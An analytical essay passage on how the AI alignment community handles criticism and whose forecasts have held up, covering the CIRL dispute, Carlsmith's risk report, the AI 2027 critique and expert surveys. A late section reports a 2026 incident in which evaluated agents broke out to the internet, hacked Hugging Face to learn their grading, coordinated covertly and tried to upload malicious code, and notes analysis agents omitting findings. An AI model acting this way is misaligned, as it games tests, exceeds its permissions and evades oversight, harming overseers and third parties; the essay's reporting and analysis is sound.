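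Suppose 90 per cent of members would call their group open if it was, and 75 per cent would if it wasn't. An observer initially thinks *u* is equally likely to be 0.8 (open) or 0.1 (closed), so with ten able critics she expects a flaw to survive about 40 per cent of the time. If a member tells her the group is open, her estimate falls only to 37 per cent. She would learn more from a list of the objections members conceded and the changes they made afterwards.

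### When rejecting criticism is reasonable

In the earlier table, a sound argument always survives its critics. In practice, critics also raise objections that seem strong but are mistaken. Suppose each critic of a sound argument has a 0.3 chance of doing this. If a group accepts 80 per cent of good and bad objections alike, a sound argument survives ten critics only 6 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a flawed one, so survival is no evidence of soundness. If the group accepts 80 per cent of good objections but only 10 per cent of bad ones, a sound argument survives 74 per cent of the time, which makes it about 11 times as likely to survive as a flawed one.

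A community may be right to reject some criticism. Longino's third norm partly serves to limit which criticisms people must attend to, since some are irrelevant to what they are trying to find out. Not everyone accepts that a community must cultivate every kind of critic, either. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, considers the worry that Longino's account would require scientists to encourage racist colleagues for the sake of diversity. Hicks argues that odious moral views are reason enough to marginalise someone, and that faulting such people for failing to take up criticism misses what is wrong with them. Machine-learning researchers who doubt the AI risk argument have given no such reason to marginalise them, so members of the alignment community who reject their objections should answer them with arguments about AI.

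An observer can learn more from the community's answer to an objection than from the fact that it rejected the objection, provided the answer identifies the step where the objection fails. Longino's second norm, uptake of criticism, still applies over longer periods. Members may be right to reject any particular objection, but if they had rejected every one for twenty years, they could have been right each time only if their original case contained no mistakes.

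## How the community has treated its critics

Nobody seems to have compiled a list of the objections the alignment community has accepted and the changes that followed, but several disputes are publicly documented. These are well-known cases, mostly from the community's own forums, so they don't show how it treats the typical critic.

### The dispute over CIRL

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Stuart Russell co-wrote, proposed a game, known as CIRL, as a formal definition of the alignment problem. A person and a robot both score points for achieving what the person wants, but at first only the person knows what that is. The robot has to learn it from her behaviour, so both do better if she teaches and the robot tries to find out.

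Nearly a decade later, Dylan Hadfield-Menell complained on Twitter that the LessWrong community seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. He and Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, argued about it over several days. The exchange probably dates from 2025, because one participant said it was about two years since GPT-4's release, which was in March 2023.

Hadfield-Menell began with the story of an economist who had published a theoretical paper on alignment as a graduate student and then posted about it on LessWrong. The paper worked out what would follow from certain assumptions. According to Hadfield-Menell, readers just kept telling the economist that the assumptions were false, and as far as he knew, the economist never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't name the economist, so nobody could check the story. Habryka suspected it was misleading,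 because he considers LessWrong unusually good at discussing what follows from an assumption without endorsing it.

Hadfield-Menell then described his own experience with CIRL, which he had meant as a precise language for describing alignment problems and comparing solutions. For ten years, he said, people from the community had sought him out at his lab and at conferences to convince him that CIRL didn't solve alignment, though he had never claimed it did.

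An example with invented numbers illustrates their main objection. Suppose a robot estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to its owner. Acting has an expected value of −5, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the owner knows the action's true value and the robot lets her decide, she allows it only when it is worth +10, so the expected value is +5. The robot therefore does better by leaving her in charge. But once it is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing from her veto, even though it may be wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who offers uncertainty about goals as a complete solution. Hadfield-Menell said he understood the problem and had only identified conditions under which uncertainty would make a machine accept oversight.

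Habryka answered that LessWrong had over a hundred posts on CIRL and at least 500 comments. He had spent more than 50 hours on it, and he thought the idea had received more attention than it deserved. In his view, readers were responding to Russell, who had promoted CIRL to a much larger audience as close to a solution. Habryka found no sign that Hadfield-Menell had corrected this on the site. Hadfield-Menell confirmed that he had never posted there. He had explained the idea to many members in person, and he expected a hostile reception if he wrote about it.

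Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at Russell's Berkeley centre, supported parts of both accounts. He confirmed that Hadfield-Menell had explained CIRL to him and others as a framework, and he regretted never writing this up for LessWrong. He agreed with Habryka that Russell's version was better known and that Hadfield-Menell hadn't argued his case on the site. But he guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper, and he thought MIRI had treated it rather uncharitably. He recalled academic reviewers who also mistook a framework for an algorithm and attacked a later paper because of it. Even some work at the Berkeley centre had treated CIRL as an algorithm.

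The wording of some academic papers fits Hadfield-Menell's reading. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes CIRL as a formal definition of the problem. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which he co-wrote, describes CIRL as formalising value alignment, but under a heading that begins with "Solving", so a hurried reader could easily have thought CIRL was being presented as a solution.

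Habryka's figures show that members paid attention to CIRL, but not that they understood it. He later conceded part of this. After talking to Daniel Filan, another researcher from the Berkeley centre, he saw a point in the related work on off-switches that he had missed. He wrote that people had engaged little with the use Hadfield-Menell intended for CIRL, and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell refused to read this message because it began by disputing his account of academic norms.

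The dispute is weaker evidence about how LessWrong treats outsiders who post there, because Hadfield-Menell never did. He cited, as a reason for staying away, a comment in which Yudkowsky had answered another researcher, Jan Kulveit, by stating "the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Kulveit also disliked the comment, but noted that experienced users had voted it down before the argument on Twitter drew attention to it.

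Michael Cohen, another academic, had a related complaint. He had designed a theoretical agent and proved, under strong assumptions, that it would consider human extinction maximally bad. Few people on LessWrong took an interest, and he suspected this was partly because accepting the result would mean lowering their p(doom). Habryka blamed the paper's difficulty and said equally dense work that made the danger look worse was ignored too. Comparing the attention that equally difficult papers received could test this, but neither man offered such a comparison.

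### Karnofsky's change of mind

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong itself why he wouldn't recommend giving money to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He thought the organisation had achieved little and was too sure of its own rationality. He also objected to the AI risk argument. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between an AI that acts on its own and a "tool" that only supplies information, as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car.

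"Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique, became one of the highest-rated posts on LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, accepted much of the criticism of the organisation and described the improvements he was making. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long reply rejecting Karnofsky's argument that the institute had neglected the distinction between AI tools and AI agents.

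Karnofsky eventually moved towards the community's view of the danger, writing in 2016 that he had come to take it much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, which he then led, gave $500,000 that year to MIRI, the community's best-known organisation, despite strong reservations about its technical research.

An able critic studied the AI risk argument for years and came to accept it, which looks like good evidence for the argument. However, he spent those years working closely with people who already believed it, so a sceptic could attribute the change to their influence. The institute's response is less ambiguous, since it accepted criticism of how it was run but rejected criticism of its theory.

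### Rebuilding the argument

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, criticised the theory from inside the community. In a 2018 talk and a long 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he examined the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He thought these arguments depended heavily on the assumption that one system would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful, before anyone could notice and correct its faults.

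Garfinkel also questioned how people used the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Even if a system with terrible goals is possible, he argued, engineers aren't necessarily likely to build one, because they work on a system's abilities and goals at the same time. He still thought the risk deserved serious work, but he was surprised at how little anyone had written to scrutinise arguments on which people were basing their careers.

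Later versions of the argument avoid some of these weaknesses. The one in Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, doesn't require a sudden jump or a single dominant system. People in the community repaired the argument where Garfinkel said it was weak, though he doesn't deserve all the credit, because Paul Christiano and others had already described gradual routes to catastrophe. Most people in the community kept the conclusion. That can be reasonable, just as mathematicians often keep a theorem after replacing a faulty proof. But the community may have been going to keep this conclusion whatever happened to the argument, which would be worrying.

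Carlsmith made his own version easy to criticise by giving a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones hold:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and that understand the strategic value of power (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but are still attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
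4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until people have permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

These probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from philosophers, forecasters and safety researchers, and published them with the reviewers' own estimates. David Thorstad put the overall probability at 0.00002 per cent, Garfinkel at 0.4 per cent and Nate Soares at more than 77 per cent. Soares also objected to the format because he thinks splitting an argument into many stages tends to make the result too low.

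Few research groups would publish reviews this hostile alongside their own report. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022, so the sceptical reviews, if they changed his mind at all, didn't lower his overall estimate. He may have been right to raise it. Because the reviews are public, readers can see which step each reviewer doubted and judge those doubts for themselves.

### Prizes for changing minds

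In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its views on AI. It published the probabilities it wanted people to challenge, including a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if human-level systems arrived. The contest would have been a very good test of whether the fund revised its views in response to criticism, because the largest prizes depended on it changing one of those probabilities. FTX went bankrupt two months later, which ended the contest.

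Open Philanthropy held a smaller essay contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for work that might inform its thinking. Several winners attacked premises of the AI risk argument. Quintin Pope received one of the two first prizes for arguing that human evolution gives us no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outpace its alignment. Cohen also won a prize, for arguing that an AI trained to imitate people would probably be safe. The judges were clearly willing to reward essays that didn't make the danger look worse. But they could do so without lowering their own estimate of the risk, so the prizes are better evidence that they tolerated criticism than that it changed their minds.

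Pope also wrote *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a long attack on Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting disaster. One commenter called it one of the best things they had read in recent years on the big picture of alignment research. Another wanted more posts like it from people with backgrounds in machine learning, particularly those outside the community. Pope was already a regular on LessWrong and knew its vocabulary, so these comments don't show how readers would have treated a stranger.

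Barnett and colleagues received a less friendly reply when their essay attacking untestable stories of doom appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter objected to their insistence on empirical evidence, said that Yudkowsky had anticipated it, and linked to a page about "logical rudeness". Others answered the essay at greater length, so this comment shouldn't be taken to represent the forum.

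### Correcting AI 2027

The dispute over *AI 2027* shows how the community handles a technical criticism. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published this scenario of AI overtaking people within a few years. They also published a model of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. In June a physicist who writes as titotal posted a long critique of the model on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Substack.

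One complaint was that the model sometimes gave nearly the same date whatever abilities AI started with. It measured ability by the length of task an AI can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

10*T*(1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

The total never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* is. With a first doubling of five months, 20 doublings take about 44 months and 40 take about 49. An AI that starts a million times further behind (20 more doublings) therefore arrives only about five months later. A result like this depends far more on the assumed acceleration than on how capable AI is now, though a forecaster might have reasons to expect accelerating progress.

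Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He and Kokotajlo then thanked titotal for finding some mistakes, promised to fix most of them and paid a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to the critique, reports that Lifland soon released an updated version that dealt with some of the problems. The forecasters later gave a fuller answer in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, where they disagreed with most of the criticisms, denied that the errors made the model "bad", and said a new one was coming.

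In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised titotal's work and took the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast from 2027 to 2028 as a response to events since publication. Kokotajlo corrected him in a LessWrong comment, explaining that he had moved to 2028 before the scenario came out, when it was too late to rewrite everything. An observer looking for signs that the community had acted on criticism could easily have credited the change to titotal or to later events.

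The team chose its date before doing most of the detailed modelling. One member recalled that they had set the scenario in 2027 mainly because of his own median forecast, which he based on various arguments and a crude early version of one of the later models. They could therefore accept corrections to the model and keep their conclusion without being dishonest, but accepting the corrections also required them to give up little. To change their minds, titotal would have had to refute the earlier arguments as well.

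### Votes, membership and jargon

Anyone can post on LessWrong. Habryka contrasted this with academic publishing, where an outsider may spend months learning a field's conventions, wait half a year and then receive a confused rejection. Esben Kran, who took Hadfield-Menell's side on several points, replied that machine-learning venues usually give feedback within a month. Posting on LessWrong is still easier than publishing at a conference, but readers' votes affect how many people see a post.

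When two anonymous critics published an attack on the AI safety company Conjecture, about eight votes gave it 30 points within a few hours, because votes from established users count for more. One reader thought it unfair that people were voting for it without commenting. The critics suggested that some voters already agreed with them, some liked criticism in general, and others wanted to see what people would say. So a high score for a critical post doesn't show that readers accept the criticism. LessWrong now lets people vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from whether they think it's worth reading, and the researcher Andrew Critch thinks this has helped.

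Votes could also wear down dissenters over time. One alignment researcher wrote that most readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum held assumptions about AI that he didn't share. He loosely called these assumptions "the MIRI viewpoint". Another user asked whether he saw this in the votes, the choice of topics or the replies. The answer matters because changing the voting system wouldn't fix a shortage of posts from other points of view.

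A writer who had argued for alternatives to alignment said three things draw dismissive comments: an unfamiliar author, unfamiliar reasoning and an unwelcome conclusion. The writer thought a post could overcome two of these but not all three. This is one person's explanation of a poor reception, and a bad post would also have been received poorly. If the writer is right, a newcomer with a new objection to the AI risk argument can expect to be dismissed, because all three apply.

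The Alignment Forum is harder to join. According to Transformer, its moderators advise people who want to join to produce a lot of great alignment work and post it on LessWrong. A professor who publishes only at conferences would have to start writing for a forum she may not read. Such rules can keep out spam and shallow comments, and sometimes they protect the sceptics. After a public debate about AI risk that included Yann LeCun, one member asked whether anyone could make a certain book "mandatory reading for these people", and added that anyone stupid enough to argue that way was probably too stupid to build anything dangerous. A moderator removed the comment from the Alignment Forum but left it on LessWrong. He explained that pointing out a basic flaw in someone's approach can look just like a cheap shot, and that such disagreements need more careful treatment. The member accepted the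 decision.

Specialised language is another barrier, and not only for people who are new to AI. Hadfield-Menell remembered digging through a "weird jargon-y literature" before he could contribute. Critch also warned that when someone writes that a good future requires some measure, readers reliably object that the measure isn't enough to guarantee one. He recommended opening every post with a warning that the proposal won't save the world by itself, which he guessed would prevent three quarters of these replies. An outsider is unlikely to know to include such a warning.

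None of these accounts measures how many people have stayed away because of votes, rules or jargon. Critch and Kulveit have both had bad experiences on LessWrong and still use it. Kulveit distinguishes LessWrong's active users from an older group around MIRI and from people who simply defer to that group. He finds the active users varied and often critical of the site. He thinks Hadfield-Menell's criticisms mostly don't apply to them and apply best to the people who defer.

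### What studies of the community found

In their 2024 study of the community's epistemic culture, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues examined its forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these both build the community and produce its knowledge. On this account, a contest for critics also recruits people, directs their attention and teaches them which questions matter. Their study is qualitative, so it can describe how shared beliefs might reinforce one another but can't measure how often members reject a good objection.

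People inside the field have similar worries. When Euan McLean asked 17 experts in 2024 what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, nine were concerned that it relied too much on certain theoretical arguments. Insularity was another common complaint. One LessWrong reader agreed with the first criticism but asked what alignment researchers should do instead. He thought nobody could test the methods that will lead to human-level AI because nobody has invented them yet. The interviews show that prominent members know about these faults and will discuss them publicly, but not that anyone has fixed them.

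Transformer adds some reasons why insularity persists. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, explained that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a non-profit, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. These are sensible reasons for people in a hurry. They also mean that fewer strangers examine the work before others begin to rely on it. Researchers in natural-language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of language models ignore mainstream venues and then reinvent existing methods. (Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also pays for much of AI safety research, so here too the field's money supported criticism of the field.)

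### Which criticisms led to changes

In these cases, the community changed most quickly and clearly when critics targeted particular models and organisations. Muehlhauser reformed the Singularity Institute, and Lifland corrected a forecast. Critics of the main premises received long replies, published reviews and sometimes prizes, and people rewrote parts of the argument. It is harder to find anyone who publicly lowered their estimate of the danger in response.

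That difference isn't enough to show bias. An error in a formula is easier to demonstrate than an error in a claim about the goals of future machines. Suppose 90 per cent of technical objections are correct but only 20 per cent of objections to the premises are. A fair-minded group that accepted 80 per cent of the correct objections and none of the others would accept 72 per cent of the technical objections and 16 per cent of the objections to the premises. A biased group could produce the same figures. To distinguish the two groups, an observer would have to judge whether the rejected objections were correct, and she was looking at the community's openness in the hope of avoiding that.

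The evidence that insiders fare better than outsiders is weaker. Karnofsky was an outsider in 2012, and titotal is a persistent critic of the community's forecasts, yet both brought about changes. Both wrote at length on the community's forums in terms its members understood, and Karnofsky's opinion could also affect donations. Hadfield-Menell had better academic credentials for judging CIRL than almost anyone who discussed it on LessWrong, but he stayed off the site, and what he meant never became widely known there. Taking part on the forums seems to have mattered more than belonging to the community.

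However, this comparison leaves out people who gave up early. If Hadfield-Menell's story about the economist is accurate, the economist had a bad experience, left, and had no later influence to trace. There could be many such people or very few. One could find out by taking a random sample of critical posts by newcomers, asking independent experts to judge the objections, and checking which ones got a proper answer and whether the critic posted again.

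In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that early AI safety researchers paid too little attention to the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development. He says some later changed their minds about a pause but never publicly acknowledged the earlier mistake. If he is right, the community accepts more criticism than its public record shows. But newcomers can't learn from a mistake nobody admits, and the critics who were right about it get no credit the next time they object.

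## Whose judgments have held up

Anyone can check a dated forecast, whereas a change of mind leaves no record unless it is announced. Both sides of the AI dispute have predicted how fast the technology would advance and, in some cases, how it would behave.

### When machines will outperform people

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers in four surveys when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year by which they thought this had an even chance of happening. The dates come from Portfolio and the numbers of respondents from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

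| Survey | Respondents | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

It is too early to know whether these dates are right. But a forecaster who expects her next estimate to be earlier should move her current one earlier, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that researchers were slow to react to the evidence. It suggests this only weakly, because each survey reached different people, and because 12 of the 19 years of revision came between the surveys before and after the release of ChatGPT, and one real surprise could explain that shift.

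The direction of the change is more informative than any of the dates, because the dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, researchers asked about automating every occupation gave 2098, although a machine that does every task better could presumably do every job. Answers to that question have moved earlier too, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

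### What the tournament forecasters expected

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters failed to reach agreement after months of argument. The tournament also included short-term questions, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

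| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The results probably favour the experts' view of AI progress by roughly between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the four outcomes to be independent, and they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

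The experts were further off than the superforecasters about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. Perhaps people who specialise in a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, which made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

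*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes earlier contests, beginning in 2021, in which Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict progress on MATH and MMLU. The forecasters also guessed too low, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. But this time AI experts underestimated progress by even more than the forecasters. So it isn't clear which group predicts AI better, though both have usually underestimated its progress.

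The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, which is the tournament's most useful result for the dispute about danger. If the best forecasters had also been the most worried, or the least, an observer would have had a reason to trust that side. The test could easily have missed a modest relationship, since many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

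### The alignment community's forecasts

The community's early record is mixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky at first believed that advanced AI would be friendly, according to the Los Angeles Times. By 2008, when he debated Robin Hanson, he expected that a small project might find the right ideas and build a program that would rapidly improve itself. Hanson expected slower progress, spread over many organisations. So far Hanson has been closer on who would build advanced AI, since several large companies are doing it at enormous cost and none has left the others far behind. But he also expected AI to need much specialised knowledge and many separate tools, while Yudkowsky put more weight on general methods of learning. The success of general-purpose language models favours Yudkowsky's view.

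Neither of them foresaw that the leading systems would learn mainly by predicting human writing. This matters for the AI risk argument because the question of whether machines would pick up human values looked different when people imagined programmers writing those values down.

*AI 2027* offers a more recent and much more detailed test. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues assessed their predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on their quantitative predictions was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of their other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a development they expected in two years would take about three.

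Their clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. They had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. They had imagined that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now think the lead is two months at most.

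The 65 per cent figure depends on several choices. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 per cent, but seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. The length of coding task that AI can complete was either on pace or a third too slow, depending on whether it is compared with a typical run of the team's model or with the team's original published graph, which contained an error. The team disclosed all of this and conceded that one of its successful predictions was easy because it was already true when written, but the team was still grading its own predictions.

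Some misses also come from being specific. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague stories are more likely to come true, but that working out the details is useful even when a particular detail is improbable. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, also has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one (that freely available models would fade) as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade.

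The *AI 2027* team overestimated the pace of AI progress, while most other forecasters underestimated it, and during 2025 its members moved their own dates later. Their record on pace is respectable, but the predictions they graded were mostly about products, revenues and test scores. The part of the scenario in which AI escapes human control comes later, so nobody can grade it yet.

### The claim about Covid

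The commenter who defended LessWrong's openness also cited its record on Covid. Members did warn early. At the end of February 2020, Jacob Falkovich urged people in his essay *Seeing the Smoke* to prepare without waiting for it to become socially acceptable, and forum users were already collecting practical advice. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until 11 March.

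Nobody seems to have systematically compared LessWrong's Covid forecasts with anyone else's, though, and some experts were early too. In February the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch publicly predicted that 40 to 70 per cent of people might catch the virus within a year. Someone who deferred to him would have been as well prepared as a LessWrong reader.

False alarms also matter. Suppose one group warns about 90 per cent of the outbreaks that become pandemics and 10 per cent of those that don't, while a more nervous group warns about 90 per cent of the former and 60 per cent of the latter. Both groups would have been equally likely to be right about Covid, so we can't tell from that success which kind of group LessWrong is. We would have to look at what its members said about outbreaks that didn't become pandemics.

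Even a very good record on Covid would support only some of the community's judgments about AI. It would show that members can take an alarming argument seriously before it is respectable, and perhaps that they understand exponential growth better than most people. But their judgments about Covid could draw on daily case counts and previous pandemics, neither of which helps much to predict what goals a trained system will acquire.

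### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, call this the most prominent of several such cases. In others, OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. According to Insider.gr, the researchers running the July evaluation didn't know what the agents were doing, and other AI developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

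Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 took part in the attack. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) adds that the AI agents that helped analyse the evidence repeatedly left things out and were overconfident. The investigators also made major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data, so outsiders depended on the company's cooperation to establish what happened.

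The incident confirms an important part of what the alignment community predicted. The agents had a harmless aim, to get a good mark, but they sought access, coordinated and broke their instructions because doing so helped them achieve it. Russell's machine resists being switched off for the same kind of reason. People who expected such behaviour only in contrived demonstrations, or expected the operators to notice it at once, were wrong in this case.

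The agents' behaviour is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. They sought information about a test, which doesn't show that more capable systems would seek lasting control over people, or that they could keep it while people tried to stop them. It also doesn't show whether better training and monitoring can solve the problem.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the evidence goes. Suppose an observer considers three possibilities:

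- AI systems will reliably stay within their instructions (40 per cent).
- They will break instructions to do well at their tasks, but developers will manage to correct this (40 per cent).
- They will break instructions, and the problem will grow until people lose control (20 per cent).

Suppose also that an incident like this one had a 10 per cent chance under the first possibility, 60 per cent under the second and 70 per cent under the third. After the incident, the three probabilities are about 10, 57 and 33 per cent. She should worry considerably more, but nearly all of that is because reliable obedience now looks much less likely. The incident hardly helps her decide whether developers can fix the problem, which is what informed sceptics and believers mostly disagree about.

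### How each side read the incidents

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most alarmed by how the agents communicated and by what he saw as their selflessness. He wrote in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) that he had become more worried about people losing a conflict with machines. Futrelle concluded in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the AI safety community largely saw a crisis for alignment that would worsen as agents learned to reason covertly.

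Sceptics objected to describing AI agents as "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who say they have no expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own accord. It also describes a common rebuttal, which blames the agents' behaviour on poor programming and weak security.

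The objection about volition doesn't address the AI risk argument, and neither does the question of why a machine would be evil. The two writers come close to admitting this when they add that software needn't be autonomous to do terrible damage. The point about security is better, since weak security explains how the agents got out, though not why hundreds of them cooperated to do it. If stronger security reliably keeps such agents in, the danger is smaller than it looked in July. If it works only until agents become better hackers, it just delays the danger, and the sceptics haven't answered the argument.

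Kapoor and Narayanan present their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Yann LeCun still considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as saying the biggest danger is a few organisations gaining control of AI, and with it people's access to information.

The incidents didn't settle whether AI is already dangerous, even among insiders who are very worried about the future. Evan Hubinger, for example, said the risk from current models was low, according to the Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

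### Speed and danger

Forecasts of AI's pace are relevant to how dangerous it is, though they don't settle the question. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period this century if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds to the danger because it leaves society less time to adapt.

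So a forecaster who underestimated the pace should also raise her estimate of the danger. If she thought rapid progress had a 20 per cent chance and slow progress an 80 per cent chance, these figures would give her an overall estimate of 3.6 per cent. If she now thinks rapid progress has a 60 per cent chance, her estimate nearly doubles to 6.8 per cent, though she still thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely.

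AI researchers as a group haven't always raised their estimates of risk when they came to expect advanced AI sooner. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median estimated probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2022. It was still about 5 per cent in 2023, after the expected date for machines that outperform people had moved 12 years closer.

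Famous successes are also a poor guide to anyone's reliability. Lewis made this point about mavericks, and it applies equally to sceptics who correctly dismissed a fashionable fear. A fair comparison would need every prediction each side made, with probabilities, before anyone knew the outcomes. The tournament comes closest to this, and its results favour neither side on the question of danger.

The pessimists' central claim, that AI may cause human extinction, can't have a track record. Nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true. If extinction doesn't happen, they can say for many years that the dangerous systems haven't arrived yet, or that their warnings helped. Shorter-range predictions about how AI systems will behave are the best substitute, but only if both sides write down differing predictions in advance.

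### Experts who changed position

Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He and Clark have become more alarmed, but both were already worried about AI. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade seemed not unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He too had become worried well before the incidents.

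It's harder to find prominent sceptics whom the incidents converted. Some of the apparent shift may come from people saying publicly what they already thought. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a LessWrong post from September, welcomes everyone finally "saying the thing, out loud". Jacob Coxon claimed that executives who chose their words carefully in the press had expressed fear to him in private. Anyone who relied on their earlier public statements would have overestimated how sceptical they were, and would now overestimate how much their views had changed.

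Researchers still disagreed in polls taken after the incidents. In Cybernews's October survey, a little over four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, no higher a share than in AI Impacts' survey nearly two years earlier. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than half wanted to slow or temporarily suspend the development of the most powerful models. The Cybernews and AI Impacts surveys asked different questions, and the Cybernews sample was small, so comparing them could easily miss a real change in opinion. The 50 Nordic researchers and experts polled by a Swedish newspaper were similarly split. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, while others thought the evidence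 very weak or refused to estimate the risk.

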